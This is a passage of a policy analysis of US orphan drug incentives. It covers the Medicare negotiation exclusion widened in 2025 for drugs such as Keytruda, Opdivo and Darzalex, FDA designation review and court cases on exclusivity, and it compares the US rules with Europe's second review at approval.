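| Darzalex | November 2015 | None | 2027 | Never, unless the FDA approves a common use |

Yervoy, another melanoma drug, loses the most time of the first three, because seven years passed before the FDA approved it for kidney cancer. Its 11-year wait would have ended in 2022 under the old law, but before 2026 CMS could not select drugs based on what Medicare spends in clinics and doctors' offices.

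Darzalex treats multiple myeloma and a second rare disease, in which abnormal proteins build up in the organs. Its approval for the second disease would have made it eligible for Medicare price negotiation under the 2022 law. Darzalex is now exempt as long as the FDA approves it only for rare diseases. Jakafi and the leukemia drug Venclexta are exempt for the same reason.

Keytruda and Darzalex benefit from the 2025 law in different ways, and the case against each also differs. Darzalex is a rare-disease drug that sells very well. Keytruda was the world's best-selling drug in 2024, with $29.5 billion in global sales according to Senator Peter Welch's *No Big Blockbuster Bailouts Act* (2025), and has been approved for a common cancer for more than a decade. Its one-year delay in Medicare negotiation does not depend on how many of its patients have a rare disease today.

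### The cost to Medicare

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, first put the cost of the wider exclusion at $4.9 billion over 2025–2034, then raised it to $8.8 billion in October 2025. The first estimate left out Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*. If those three drugs account for the whole increase, they make up $3.9 billion, or 44%, of the new estimate.

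CBO also gave a range of $6.7 billion to $10.9 billion, depending on how CMS treats new versions of these drugs. Keytruda and Opdivo were originally intravenous, but their makers have since introduced versions injected under the skin, which contain an added enzyme. CMS's earlier guidance treated a combination of two active ingredients as a separate drug with its own waiting period, so a company could avoid a negotiated price by moving patients to the new version. If the new versions would have escaped negotiation anyway, the orphan exclusion costs Medicare less.

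In June 2026, CMS proposed to count both versions as one drug. The agency described the change as closing a "loophole" (Gardner, 2026, *Medicare drug price rule may target under-the-skin Keytruda and Opdivo*). In November, it made the negotiation framework permanent (Kansteiner, 2026, *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*). If CMS treats the versions as one drug, CBO's higher figure is the better estimate of the exclusion's cost.

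KFF finds that the $8.8 billion lost to the wider exclusion is close to 10% of the $98.5 billion that CBO had expected Medicare to save from negotiation over ten years. CBO has since found that negotiation and a related rebate program reduced spending by less than it first estimated, so the exclusion's share of the savings is probably larger.

#### Which drugs CMS selected in 2026

CMS has published prices for 13 drugs from its 2026 round. Erleada, Kisqali, Verzenio and Lenvima treat cancer. Orencia, Cosentyx, Entyvio and Cimzia treat arthritis, psoriasis or inflammatory bowel disease. Trulicity and Tradjenta treat diabetes, Biktarvy treats HIV, Anoro Ellipta treats chronic lung disease, and Rexulti treats psychiatric conditions. This was Tradjenta's second negotiation. Xeljanz and Xolair dropped out when competing copies came on the market, and CMS removed Botox after a court order.

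Keytruda would almost certainly have been on the list under the 2022 law. Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion on it in 2023, excluding Medicare Advantage, the part of the program that private insurers run. Among the drugs CMS did select, spending was highest on Trulicity, at $4.8 billion in 2025 including Medicare Advantage. Opdivo, at $2.0 billion in 2023, would probably have made the list too, since the lowest spending on any drug with a negotiated price was $768 million. Darzalex would not have been on the list, because its 11 years did not end until November 2026.

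CMS selects a fixed number of drugs each year, so leaving out Keytruda and Opdivo let it select two cheaper drugs at least a year earlier than it otherwise would have. Medicare got the savings on those drugs sooner but lost the savings on Keytruda and Opdivo, which are both very expensive.

Lenvima shows that an early orphan approval does not always delay negotiation. The FDA approved it as an orphan drug for thyroid cancer in 2015, then approved it for kidney cancer in 2016. Because it is a small-molecule drug, it had to wait only seven years, a period that ended before 2026 under either law. Its negotiated price is 46% below what Medicare paid in 2025 before rebates.

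#### What patients pay

The effect on patients depends on which part of Medicare covers the drug. For drugs that doctors administer, such as Keytruda, patients in traditional Medicare owe 20% of the price, with no annual limit. KFF calculates that this is about $15,000 a year for Keytruda. A 22% discount, the average in the first round of negotiations, would reduce that by about $3,300. Most patients have other insurance that covers some or all of their share, so much of the saving would go to those insurers.

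KFF's 22% figure may be too low. CMS estimates that the prices from the 2026 round would have reduced net spending on those drugs by 33% or 45%, depending on whether the calculation includes another discount that manufacturers already pay. With a 33% reduction, a Keytruda patient's share of the cost would fall by about $5,000 a year.

A lower price may save patients nothing on pills from a pharmacy, because Medicare capped each patient's annual spending on these drugs at $2,100 in 2026. A single Jakafi prescription at $16,700 reaches the cap, and would still reach it if the price fell by 22%. The government and the insurers that run Medicare drug plans would get almost all of the benefit from a lower Jakafi price.

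### The case for covering second rare diseases

The drug industry argued that the 2022 rule discouraged companies from testing an orphan drug in a second rare disease. The reasoning is sound. Suppose a company sells a small-molecule drug for one rare disease. The FDA approved the drug eight years ago, its patents have six years left, and Medicare spends $800 million a year on it. A negotiated price 40% lower would cost the company $320 million a year.

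Under the 2022 rule, the company would have lost its exclusion by getting a designation for a second rare disease. If the negotiated price applied for the last four years of the patents, the company would have lost $1.28 billion. A second disease that brought in $100 million of profit a year would have earned at most $600 million over the six years, so the company would not have pursued it even if the trial cost nothing.

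Some companies reported making this kind of decision. In October 2022, Alnylam announced that it would not start a planned late-stage trial of one of its drugs in Stargardt disease, a rare cause of blindness, while it assessed the new law. The drug had just won approval for a different rare disease. Alnylam's explanation fits the law's incentives, although companies that want a law changed have a reason to blame it for their decisions. BioCentury's *CBO confirms unexpected costs of Orphan Cures Act* (2025) describes the 2025 change as an attempt to fix an unintended effect of the 2022 law.

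But the problem was limited to drugs with large Medicare sales. The law exempts any drug on which Medicare spends less than a set amount, about $213 million for the 2026 round. Above that amount, CMS negotiates only for the highest-ranked drugs. Many rare diseases mainly affect children, few of whom have Medicare. Most orphan drugs therefore faced little risk under the 2022 rule. The risk could have grown, because CMS will add up to 20 drugs a year from 2027, according to HFMA's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program and Medicare Prescription Drug Benefit Program* (2026), a summary from an association of health care finance managers. Companies choose their trials years ahead, and a drug that ranks too low for negotiation today may rank high enough in ten years.

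A spokesperson for the industry's trade group defended the wider exclusion by telling Fierce Healthcare that more than 90% of rare diseases still have no approved treatment. That is a good reason to reward research into those diseases, but the exclusion also rewards companies for research they had already finished. The negotiation law passed in 2022, so the promise of an exemption cannot have encouraged the trials behind Darzalex's approval for a second rare disease in 2021 or Keytruda's approvals in 2014 and 2015.

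Congress could have limited the wider exclusion to drugs that won a second rare-disease approval after the law passed. Companies would have had the same incentive to start new trials, and Medicare could still have negotiated the price of Darzalex. BioCentury calls the gains to the makers of Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex an unintentional windfall. CBO's first estimate left out those three drugs, so lawmakers may well not have known how much the change would cost.

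### A new reason to avoid common diseases

Since the 2025 law, a company can add a second rare disease, or any number of them, to a drug's approved uses without losing the exclusion. FDA approval for a common disease still ends the exclusion and starts the seven-year or 11-year wait, after which CMS can negotiate one price for all the drug's uses.

Suppose the drug in the earlier example has approval for two rare diseases and 12 years left on its patents. If the company sought approval for a common cancer today, a negotiated price could take effect in about nine years and apply for the last three years of the patents. That would cost the company $960 million on its existing Medicare sales.

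If approval for the common cancer would add $300 million of profit a year, or $3.6 billion over 12 years, the company should seek it. Large markets are worth far more than the exclusion, so the maker of a future Keytruda would still seek approval for lung cancer. But approval might add much less if doctors already prescribe the drug off-label for the common cancer, because Medicare pays for some off-label uses that treatment guidelines support. If approval added only $60 million a year, or $720 million over 12 years, the company would do better to leave the common use off the label, and patients and doctors would lose the trial that could have shown whether the drug works for it.

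The company could also delay by three years. The negotiated price would then take effect only when the patents expired, so the company would avoid the whole $960 million loss. In the case with the larger market, it would lose $900 million in profit by waiting. That leaves it $60 million ahead before accounting for timing, but most companies would not give up profit now for savings about a decade later. Delay is more attractive when the common market is small or when the company can still make most of the sales off-label.

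The wait before negotiation now starts when a drug is approved for a common disease, which removes a reason to delay approval for a rare one. Under the 2022 law, a drug's first approval started the wait even if it was for a rare disease, so a company planning to seek approval for both kinds of disease had a reason to hold back the rare one. It can now bring the drug to patients with the rare disease as soon as it is ready, without losing any time before negotiation. For a drug like Keytruda, this is the best argument for the new rule, but the argument applies only to drugs that companies have yet to launch.

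A company might be able to regain the exclusion for a drug that has lost it. Under the June 2026 proposal, CMS would ignore withdrawn approvals when it decides whether a drug is approved only for rare diseases. A company whose drug has one minor use in a common disease could apparently withdraw that approval shortly before the wait ended, and doctors could keep prescribing the drug for that use off-label. CMS discussed a related case, in which a drug regains the exclusion and later loses it again, but it knew of no examples and thought one was unlikely.

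KFF warns that such responses could raise the cost to Medicare beyond CBO's estimate. They would be hard to detect, because when a company never seeks approval for a common disease, outsiders cannot tell whether it was protecting its price or doubted that the drug would work.

### The attempt to repeal the wider exclusion

Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Catherine Cortez Masto, introduced a repeal bill in October 2025, the same week CBO published its new estimate. The bill would let Medicare negotiate the price of any orphan drug on which it spent more than $400 million a year, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Welch, Cortez Masto Introduce Bill to Block Republicans’ Big Pharma Bailout*. Arnold Ventures (2025), a philanthropy that supports repeal and partly funded KFF's analysis, puts annual Medicare spending on Darzalex at about $2 billion, well over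 that threshold. Congress had not passed the bill when CMS wrote the wider exclusion into its proposed rules in June 2026.

The $400 million limit is almost twice the amount below which every drug is already exempt, so companies with smaller orphan drugs would keep some extra protection. They could add a second rare disease without losing it, as long as total Medicare spending stayed under the limit. But a company whose drug already brought in $380 million from one rare disease would again risk losing protection by adding a second use, because even a small one could push the drug over the limit.

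## What the FDA can check and where its power stops

All orphan drug incentives, from the tax credit to the exemption from Medicare negotiation, depend on an FDA designation. The agency usually grants it years before a drug reaches the market, after checking how many people have the disease and whether the drug could plausibly help them. When a drug qualifies by patient numbers, the FDA does not consider whether the company needs the incentives. If the drug later earns billions, the agency almost never has grounds to revoke the designation.

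### From request to decision

A company that requests orphan designation must make a scientific case for the drug, document the number of patients, and submit all the relevant data it has, including unfavorable results. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires it to state where the drug is already sold and for what uses. For vaccines, diagnostic products and preventive drugs, the company counts the people who would receive the product each year instead of those with a diagnosis.

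The FDA can also ask how many people have each of the other diseases the drug treats or the company is studying. The agency can learn this way that a drug has several sizable markets, but no rule allows it to combine them.

Reviewers in the FDA's Office of Orphan Products Development enter the information in a standard template. They are supposed to compare the company's patient estimate with independent sources, and a second reviewer checks their work. If something is missing, the agency writes to the company, which has a year to respond.

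*GAO Raises Questions on FDA's Orphan Drug Designation Process* (Brennan, 2018) reports that the FDA received 185 requests for orphan designation in 2008 and 527 in 2017. About 200 requests were awaiting review by mid-2017. That September, the FDA's commissioner announced that staff had reviewed every request more than 120 days old (Gottlieb, 2017, *FDA is Advancing the Goals of the Orphan Drug Act*). He also promised that the agency would answer new requests within 90 days.

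By April 2018, the office had granted 71% of the 3,690 requests it received from 2008 through 2017 and denied 5%. Another 21% were pending the company's answer to the FDA's concerns, and companies had withdrawn 2%. When the office did not grant a request, the usual reason was a weak scientific case for the drug. Companies know the threshold before they apply and can correct a faulty request, so the low denial rate does not prove that the reviews were lax.

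### The 2018 audit

In March 2017, three Republican senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the program still served its original purpose. KFF Health News had just published its investigation of best-selling drugs with orphan approvals. In *Orphan Drugs*, the GAO (2018) examined the 148 review templates that FDA staff had completed by March 2018 for requests received in the last three months of 2017.

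At least 102 of the templates were missing information, according to Koblitz's *Orphan Report* (2018). The GAO found that 48 lacked the drug's US marketing history, which would show whether the company already sold it for a common disease. Nearly 60% left out regulatory history, such as action other agencies had taken against the drug, according to KFF Health News' *Government Investigation Finds Flaws In the FDA's Orphan Drug Program*.

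The most serious gap was that, in 23 of the 148 reviews (about 16%), staff recorded no independent check of the company's estimate of the number of patients. The GAO warned that without such checks the office "cannot be assured that quality information is consistently informing its designation determinations" (quoted in Pharmaceutical Commerce, *GAO mostly okays FDA's approval process for rare disease designations*, 2018).

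Reviewers may have made some checks without recording them. John Dicken, who directed the GAO's health care team, told KFF Health News that experienced reviewers might already know a drug's history and see no need to write it down. The Department of Health and Human Services pointed out that many drugs have no regulatory history that early. The FDA had also introduced the template only that year, as part of its plan to clear the backlog, so staff may still have been getting used to it.

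Most estimates would also have to be badly wrong to change the decision. About 71% of the drugs given orphan status were for diseases with an estimated patient count below 100,000, so the true number would have to be more than double the estimate to reach the 200,000 limit. Independent checks matter much more near the limit. The highest estimate the GAO found was 199,966, and published estimates are seldom accurate to within thousands.

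For some diseases, reviewers have no data to check against. Abbey Meyers, an early advocate of the Act, told KFF Health News that many rare diseases have no population studies. She worried less about the missing checks than about the lack of a government agency willing to pay for such studies.

The GAO's only recommendation was that the FDA consistently record and evaluate the required information. The FDA agreed, and in February 2019 it revised its template and guidance and trained its reviewers on the changes. For example, reviewers now tick a box to confirm that they found no earlier designations, whereas before they might have left the section blank.

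These changes should produce better records, but they do not address the practices that worried the senators. As Brennan noted, the audit did not examine those practices. When Humira's maker requested designation for juvenile rheumatoid arthritis, a reviewer who verified the number of patients, completed the template and noted that the drug was already on sale for adults would still have had to grant the request.

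### What the law leaves out of the decision

The FDA has little discretion to refuse orphan designation once a drug qualifies. Under the Orphan Drug Act, the agency "shall" designate a drug that a company is developing for a rare disease, and must judge whether the disease is rare based on the facts as of the date of the request. These provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Designation of drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, were still in force in late July 2026.

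The FDA's regulations, as they stood that month, apply the same principle to revocation. The agency may revoke a designation if the request contained a false statement or omitted required information, or if the drug was not eligible when the company applied. The regulations expressly bar the agency from revoking a designation because the disease has since passed 200,000 patients. If the FDA revokes a designation, the company loses its exclusivity but can keep selling the drug.

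One good reason to ignore later growth in patient numbers is that an effective drug can cause it. Suppose doctors diagnose 15,000 people a year with a fatal disease, and patients live for ten years on average after diagnosis. About 150,000 people have the disease at any time. If a new drug raises average survival to 15 years, the number eventually rises to 225,000, which is above the 200,000-patient limit for orphan status. If the FDA counted patients again after approval, the company could lose its exclusivity because its drug worked.

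The FDA ignores sales and prices because Congress replaced the profit test with a patient count in 1984. Financial information now matters only on the rarely used cost-recovery route.

| | Patient count | Cost recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the United States | Fewer than 200,000 | 200,000 or more |
| What the company must show | How many people have a diagnosis | That US sales cannot reasonably be expected to cover the drug's costs |
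| Financial evidence | None | Past and future costs, plus the expected price, market share and revenue for the first seven years |
| Who checks the evidence | FDA reviewers, using independent sources | An independent accountant and the FDA, which may inspect the company's records |

A company that qualifies by patient count never has to tell the FDA what it plans to charge. It sends the agency a short progress report each year, but only until the FDA approves the drug and sales can begin.

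The FDA also cannot refuse a request for a new use of an approved drug because of past sales, even if the drug already earns $10 billion a year.

### Remdesivir and the patient count in March 2020

In early March 2020, Gilead requested orphan designation for the antiviral remdesivir as a treatment for Covid-19. The FDA announced on March 23 that it had granted the request. By that day, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 44,183 cases in the United States, according to *Orphan Drug Designation For Remdesivir Is 'Consistent' With Precedent* (Sandburg, 2020). Two days later the total was above 60,000, and Michigan Public (2020) reported that it would probably pass 200,000.

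Frank Sasinowski, a former FDA official who drafted the Act's regulations, told Sandburg that the agency had applied them as intended. He said the rules were meant to "take a snapshot" of the number of patients when a request arrives. The FDA had counted patients this way for AZT, an AIDS drug, in July 1985, even though everyone suspected that AIDS would eventually affect more than 200,000 people.

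Sasinowski also argued that companies needed an incentive because the pandemic might end before they could test, manufacture and supply a treatment. This was reasonable in March 2020, when nobody knew how long demand for a Covid-19 drug would last. But the risk came from uncertainty about the pandemic's course, which a patient count does not measure. A drug for a disease that stayed at 44,183 cases would have had a much smaller potential market than a Covid-19 drug.

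Critics wanted the FDA to revoke the drug's orphan designation. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that taxpayers had already spent tens of millions of dollars developing the drug. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, considered a formal petition. A petition based on the rising number of cases could not have succeeded, so the group's director suggested arguing that the FDA had lacked enough evidence when it granted the designation.

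The dispute ended on March 25, 2020, when Gilead asked the FDA to rescind remdesivir's orphan designation and gave up all the benefits that came with it (Gilead, 2020). Citeline's *Gilead's Request To Revoke Remdesivir Orphan Designation Reflects Pandemic Pressures* reports that the FDA rescinded it the same day and that Europe's regulator said it would not grant orphan status to a Covid-19 treatment. The FDA's rules let a company withdraw a designation at any time.

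Gilead said that one benefit of orphan status for remdesivir was not having to submit a plan for studies in children, which can take up to 210 days to review. It no longer needed the designation to save that time, because regulators were already speeding up their work on the drug. The company may well have valued the faster review, but public criticism had also given it a reason to give up the designation. Had Gilead kept the designation, it would almost certainly have remained valid as the pandemic grew.

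### Buprenorphine and a forecast the FDA could reopen

The FDA has revoked the orphan designation of a drug with large sales, but it could do so only because the drug had qualified on the cost-recovery route. Buprenorphine received the designation in 1994 as a treatment for opioid addiction, which was not a rare disease. Proskauer's *H.R. 4712* (2020) explains that the company had forecast low sales by assuming that only the few clinics dispensing methadone would be allowed to prescribe the drug. The FDA approved two buprenorphine products, Subutex and Suboxone, in 2002, and together they brought in billions of dollars.

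In 2017, the FDA approved Sublocade, Indivior's monthly buprenorphine injection. Buprenorphine's 1994 orphan designation carried over to the new product, although the drug had long been profitable. Braeburn, a rival, had developed a long-acting buprenorphine injection called Brixadi. If Sublocade received orphan exclusivity, Braeburn would have to wait until 2024 to sell Brixadi.

Braeburn petitioned the FDA, which revoked the designation in November 2019. The agency found that the sponsor should not have assumed a constant market for seven years, because the laws restricting treatment might change or more clinics might open. The sponsor had also left other possible forms of buprenorphine out of its estimates of costs and revenue. The agency found that slight changes to the assumptions, such as the forecast of 104,000 users, would have turned the expected loss into a profit (Brennan, 2019,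 *FDA to Revoke Orphan Designation for Opioid Addiction Drug Sublocade*).

The FDA revoked the designation because it concluded that the original forecast had been unreasonable when the company made it, so the drug had never been eligible. The billions in later sales may have prompted people to look at the forecast again, but they were not the reason for the revocation. A company whose careful forecast turned out to be wrong could have kept its designation.

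Citeline's *US FDA Revokes Orphan Drug Designation For Indivior's Sublocade* called the decision the first of its kind. The FDA revoked the designation 25 years after granting it, and only after a competitor with a product to sell had challenged it. By then, Subutex had had its seven years of exclusivity. Sublocade's separate three-year exclusivity kept Brixadi off the market for another year, so the revocation removed only the later part of Sublocade's protection.

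In 2020, the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a new financial test whenever the FDA approves a drug designated on the cost-recovery route. The test would have counted sales of the company's earlier products under the same designation. Representative Madeleine Dean said the bill would not affect drugs that qualified by patient count. As of April 2026, the law's exclusivity section, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Protection for Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*, does not include the test.

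### Why the FDA could end designations for children

The FDA had more freedom with designations for children with common diseases. It had created these designations itself to encourage research in children, but companies could use them to avoid pediatric studies that a later law required.

Gottlieb announced in September 2017 that the FDA would close this loophole, and the agency issued its final guidance the following July. By then, other laws encouraged pediatric research more directly. Since 1997, companies could earn six extra months of exclusivity by doing studies in children that the FDA requested, and since 2003, Congress had required pediatric studies for many new drugs and uses. The FDA credited these programs with adding information about children to the labels of more than 700 products, and concluded that it no longer needed the special designations.

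The FDA did not need a new law or regulation to end pediatric-subpopulation designations. It used a guidance document, which is not legally binding. Companies that already held such a designation kept their exemption from pediatric studies, although Congress had narrowed that exemption in 2017 for cancer drugs whose molecular targets are relevant to childhood cancers.

The FDA could act without Congress because the Orphan Drug Act had never required it to count children separately. The Act does not mention subsets of common diseases either, so the agency probably has some room to tighten its test for orphan subsets. That test requires a drug to be unsuitable for the remaining patients. A company might object that its subset is a rare "condition" in its own right.

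The FDA would have a harder time restricting serial designation. The Act requires the agency to designate a drug for any rare disease that meets the test, and refusing a sixth designation because the drug already had five would add a condition that is not in the statute. Courts have rejected the FDA's attempts to add conditions to another part of the Act.

### Exclusivity without proof of a better drug

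A company can get an orphan designation for a new version of a drug that the FDA has already approved for the same rare disease. It needs only a plausible hypothesis that its version is clinically superior, for example because it might cause fewer side effects. But the FDA refused to grant exclusivity on approval unless the company proved that its version was superior.

Two companies challenged this requirement in court. A federal district court ruled for Depomed in 2014, and an appeals court ruled for Eagle in 2020, because the Act at that time barred the FDA from approving "such drug for such disease or condition" for seven years after it approved a designated drug and did not require proof of superiority. According to FDA Law Blog's *Oops FDA Did It Again* (2021), the agency had to grant exclusivity even when the company could not confirm the hypothesis behind its designation.

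The FDA had good reason to want the requirement. Without it, a company could slightly alter an old drug, suggest that the change might make it safer, fail to show that it did, and still get seven more years of exclusivity. Companies could keep renewing protection this way without improving their drugs.

Congress wrote the FDA's requirement into the Act in August 2017. A company with a new version of an approved drug must now show greater effectiveness, greater safety or another major contribution to patient care, and the FDA must publish a summary of its findings. The amendment did not affect decisions the agency had already made, so Eagle could still win under the old wording three years later. At the end of 2020, Congress specified that the requirement covers any designated drug approved after August 18, 2017, even if it was designated earlier. Cooley notes that courts have since upheld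 the requirement, most recently in 2025, because Congress had endorsed it.

### Firdapse, Ruzurgi and the whole disease

The FDA again tried to limit the scope of a reward in the dispute over Firdapse, a drug for the muscle-weakening disease LEMS. Catalyst had launched it at a list price of about $375,000 a year. The FDA approved Firdapse for adults, then approved Ruzurgi, a rival version from the small company Jacobus, for children.

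Mayer Brown (2022) explains that everyone involved agreed Firdapse and Ruzurgi were the same drug under the Act. The dispute was over whether Firdapse's approval for adults could block Ruzurgi's approval for children. Few children have LEMS, but doctors could have prescribed Ruzurgi off-label to adults, so Catalyst risked losing sales in the much larger adult market.

The Act barred approval of the same drug for the "same disease or condition", and Catalyst's designation covered LEMS as a whole. In *Catalyst Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Becerra*, the federal appeals court held that the Act's wording was clear and that exclusivity therefore covered the whole disease (Lagoa, 2021). Jacobus Pharmaceutical Company (2022) asked the Supreme Court to restore what it called the FDA's "decades-long, consistent interpretation". The ruling stood, and the FDA set aside Ruzurgi's approval.

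The ruling could make a narrow approval much more valuable. Suppose a rare disease affects 100,000 people. A company has a designation for the whole disease but wins approval only for the 30,000 patients who have already tried another treatment. Under the FDA's rule, a rival could test the same drug in the other 70,000 and sell it to them. Under the court's reading, the rival would have to wait seven years, even if the first company never studied those patients.

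A company could therefore have chosen the group that was easiest to study and kept rivals out of the market for everyone else with the disease. The FDA's rule gave companies a reason to run trials in the remaining patients. The court held that the rule did not match the words Congress chose, without denying that it might be good policy.

The court's reading also threatened the carve-outs that let generic companies leave a protected use off their labels. In 2016, for example, Gleevec still had exclusivity for some newly diagnosed patients with a form of acute leukemia. Under *Catalyst*, that exclusivity might have blocked generics for everyone with that leukemia, but not for patients with the other cancers Gleevec treats.

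In January 2023, the FDA announced that it would obey the ruling for Firdapse but keep applying its own rule to other drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act and Catalyst Pharmaceuticals, Inc., v. Becerra* describes the resulting uncertainty for manufacturers. A company could not know whether it had exclusivity for a whole disease unless it was prepared to sue.

Neurelis sold Valtoco, a diazepam nasal spray for acute repetitive seizures. The FDA approved Libervant, a diazepam film placed inside the cheek, for children aged 2 to 5 and gave it exclusivity for that age group. When Neurelis sought approval of Valtoco for the same age group, the agency granted only tentative approval because of Libervant's exclusivity. Neurelis sued, and in February 2025 a federal district court in Washington ruled in its favor, adopting the reasoning in *Catalyst*.

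The Neurelis case shows a drawback of the FDA's narrower rule. Each company's exclusivity covers fewer patients, but several companies can hold exclusivity within one disease, and each can keep the others out of its part of the market.

### What Congress changed in 2026

Congress settled the question in section 6605 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, signed on February 3, 2026. Orphan exclusivity now blocks rival versions of a drug only for the "same approved use or indication", rather than for the whole disease. If the FDA approves a drug only for adults, the drug's exclusivity covers only adults. The FDA's regulations already followed this rule, so the agency did not have to rewrite them.

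The change applies to every designated drug, regardless of when the FDA designated or approved it. According to *FDA's Getting its Fix* (Koblitz, 2026), the agency will have to review its list of active exclusivities and determine what each one still blocks. Some companies may lose disease-wide protection they counted on when they planned their trials. But the FDA warned in 2023 that it would not recognize such protection outside the Firdapse case, so they had reason to be cautious.

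JD Supra's *Oliver Twisted Again* suggests that the amendment may help companies that want to sell generics. Under the amendment, a company also can no longer get protection for a whole disease by winning approval in one small group of patients. To get protection for the other patients, it has to study them and win approval for them too.

The 2026 law amended the section on exclusivity but did not change which drugs qualify for orphan designation. The FDA still applies the 200,000-patient threshold to each disease separately, as of the date of the request, and does not consider sales. The agency has no power to reject a drug because it already has too many designations.

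Several people the GAO interviewed in 2018 objected to giving incentives again to drugs that might be profitable anyway, while many patient groups told the agency that companies would not otherwise test those drugs in rare diseases. Between 2008 and 2017, 38.5% of orphan approvals went to drugs that the FDA had already approved for another use. Congress has not limited how many times a company can collect the incentives on one drug.

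The amendment may even increase the number of exclusivity periods. Cooley expects the FDA to favor more specific labels, which would leave more uses for later approvals, and each newly approved use can earn its own seven years. A company with a drug for six rare diseases can still hold six designations, and if the FDA approves the drug for two separate groups of patients within each disease, the company can collect 12 periods.

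## European re-testing and proposed limits on orphan rewards

The FDA decides only once, usually years before approval, whether a drug qualifies for orphan status. The European Union (EU), which has had its own orphan drug law since 2000, checks again when the drug is ready for sale. American critics have proposed other limits, including a cap on sales and a return to the profit test that Congress replaced in 1984.

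### How Europe tests a drug twice

A company first applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's counterpart to the FDA, for orphan designation. The drug must be for a life-threatening or chronically debilitating condition that affects no more than 5 in 10,000 people in the EU. If a satisfactory treatment already exists, the company must also argue that its drug would be of "significant benefit", meaning a clinically relevant advantage or a major contribution to patient care.

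The European limit of 5 in 10,000 comes to about 225,000 patients in a union of about 450 million people. The same rate would allow about 170,000 in the United States, so the European limit is a little stricter than the American one. Europe's comparison with existing treatments matters more than this difference. The FDA makes a similar comparison only when a company has a new version of a drug already approved for the disease.

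At this stage the company can rely on plausible assumptions backed by laboratory results or early clinical data, according to *Use of biomarkers in the context of orphan medicines designation* (2014). Tsigkos, Llinares and colleagues, who wrote the paper, include EMA staff and members of its orphan drug committee. The company then runs its trials and applies for marketing authorization, the EU's term for approval. One EMA committee judges whether the drug is safe and effective, and the orphan committee applies the designation criteria again, using trial results and current patient numbers. If a rival treatment has reached the market in the meantime, the company has to show that its drug improves on that too. A drug that no longer meets the orphan criteria can still go on sale, but without orphan exclusivity.

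The second test removes designations that were granted only because the disease was still rare when the sponsor applied. For example, a recount at approval would have disqualified remdesivir even if Gilead had kept the designation. Counting at approval also avoids penalizing a drug for increasing the number of patients by keeping them alive, because few people have taken it by then.

But the second test makes the reward less certain. If exclusivity would be worth €100 million and a company sees a one-in-four chance of failing the test, it should value exclusivity at €75 million when it decides whether to start trials. Some trials that the full reward would have justified will not happen.

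If the United States re-tested orphan drugs at approval, as Europe does, it could withhold exclusivity from those that failed. But companies claim the US orphan drug tax credit while their trials are under way, so Congress would have to require companies whose drugs failed to pay it back.

### Ruling out effects in other patients

The EMA accepts a subset of a common disease for orphan designation only in exceptional cases. Under the guideline that Tsigkos and colleagues describe, patients in the subset must share a measurable characteristic with a "plausible link to the condition", and the drug must be ineffective in patients without that characteristic.

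The first requirement excludes characteristics of the patient that are not part of the disease. In 2013, the committee considered a lung cancer therapy for patients with HLA-A2, an immune system marker. It was willing to accept that the therapy would not work in other patients, but objected that HLA-A2 did not define a distinct form of the cancer.

The second requirement decided a 2011 case about lung cancer with a rearranged ALK gene. The company described its drug as a specific inhibitor of the abnormal ALK protein. The committee did not accept the subset because the drug also blocked another protein, c-Met, and might therefore have some effect in patients without the rearrangement. The FDA gave orphan designation to three drugs for the same group of patients.

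The committee needed only a plausible biological effect outside the subset, not evidence that the drug helped patients there. This standard is demanding for cancer drugs because many of them block several related proteins. It also gives companies a reason not to look for other effects. Tsigkos and colleagues acknowledge that later laboratory work may reveal effects an applicant has not identified, and that scientists' understanding of biomarkers changes. Researchers first thought that the colorectal cancer drug cetuximab worked only in patients without KRAS mutations, but later studies suggested that some patients with mutations benefit too.

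Europe's rule is also stricter than the FDA's about subsets based on toxicity. Under the guideline, a favorable balance of benefit and risk in some patients is generally not enough to define a condition. A drug too dangerous for mild cases could therefore qualify as an orphan drug for severe cases at the FDA, but probably not at the EMA.

### What happened to 814 American approvals

Ding and colleagues checked whether the EU had also authorized 814 orphan indications that the FDA approved from 2011 through 2023. By the end of 2023, the EU had authorized 29% of them with orphan status and 38% without it. It had not authorized the other 33%.

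| FDA orphan approvals | Authorized in the EU with orphan status | Authorized without orphan status | Not authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (353) | 89 (25%) | 178 (50%) | 86 (24%) |
| Other diseases (461) | 146 (32%) | 130 (28%) | 185 (40%) |
| All (814) | 235 (29%) | 308 (38%) | 271 (33%) |

The 271 missing authorizations are poor evidence that the FDA is lenient, because European regulators refused only nine of them. Companies withdrew 11 applications, 19 authorizations ended or were suspended, and another 30 came after 2023. Ding and colleagues infer that companies never applied for most of the remaining 202. Small American companies were especially likely to stay out of the European market. To sell there, a company has to negotiate with many national health systems, often for lower prices than it gets at home.

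Cancer accounts for 178 of the 308 approvals that Europe authorized without orphan status, as one would expect if the EMA rejects biomarker subsets that the FDA accepts. Keytruda received repeated orphan approvals in the United States but has no European orphan designation for any use.

Ding and colleagues could not systematically compare the regulators' reasons. A drug may have failed the subset rule or the comparison with existing treatments, or its maker may never have asked for orphan status. Large companies, which held three-quarters of the cancer approvals, may have seen little need for it. The main statistical models tested one factor at a time, so they cannot separate the effect of cancer from that of company size. The associations the study found are consistent with a more lenient FDA, but they do not show how much of the gap leniency explains.

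Even a proven difference in standards would not show that the American rewards were wasted. The EMA assesses whether a drug improves on existing treatments, but it does not assess whether the drug's maker needed help. The 308 approvals show that companies will sell a drug in Europe without European orphan exclusivity. But because a company can use the same trials in both places, the companies may have run those trials because of the American rewards.

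### Europe's profit review and its repeal

Under the 2000 law, European regulators can cut a drug's exclusivity from ten years to six if, after five years, it no longer meets the orphan criteria, including when it has become profitable enough not to need protection. The FDA lacks this power. According to EMA's *Market exclusivity*, a member state has to request the reduction.

Regulators do not appear to have shortened any drug's exclusivity because of its profits. A government that requested a reduction would have to argue with the company about costs and revenue, and the law sets no profit threshold for a reduction.

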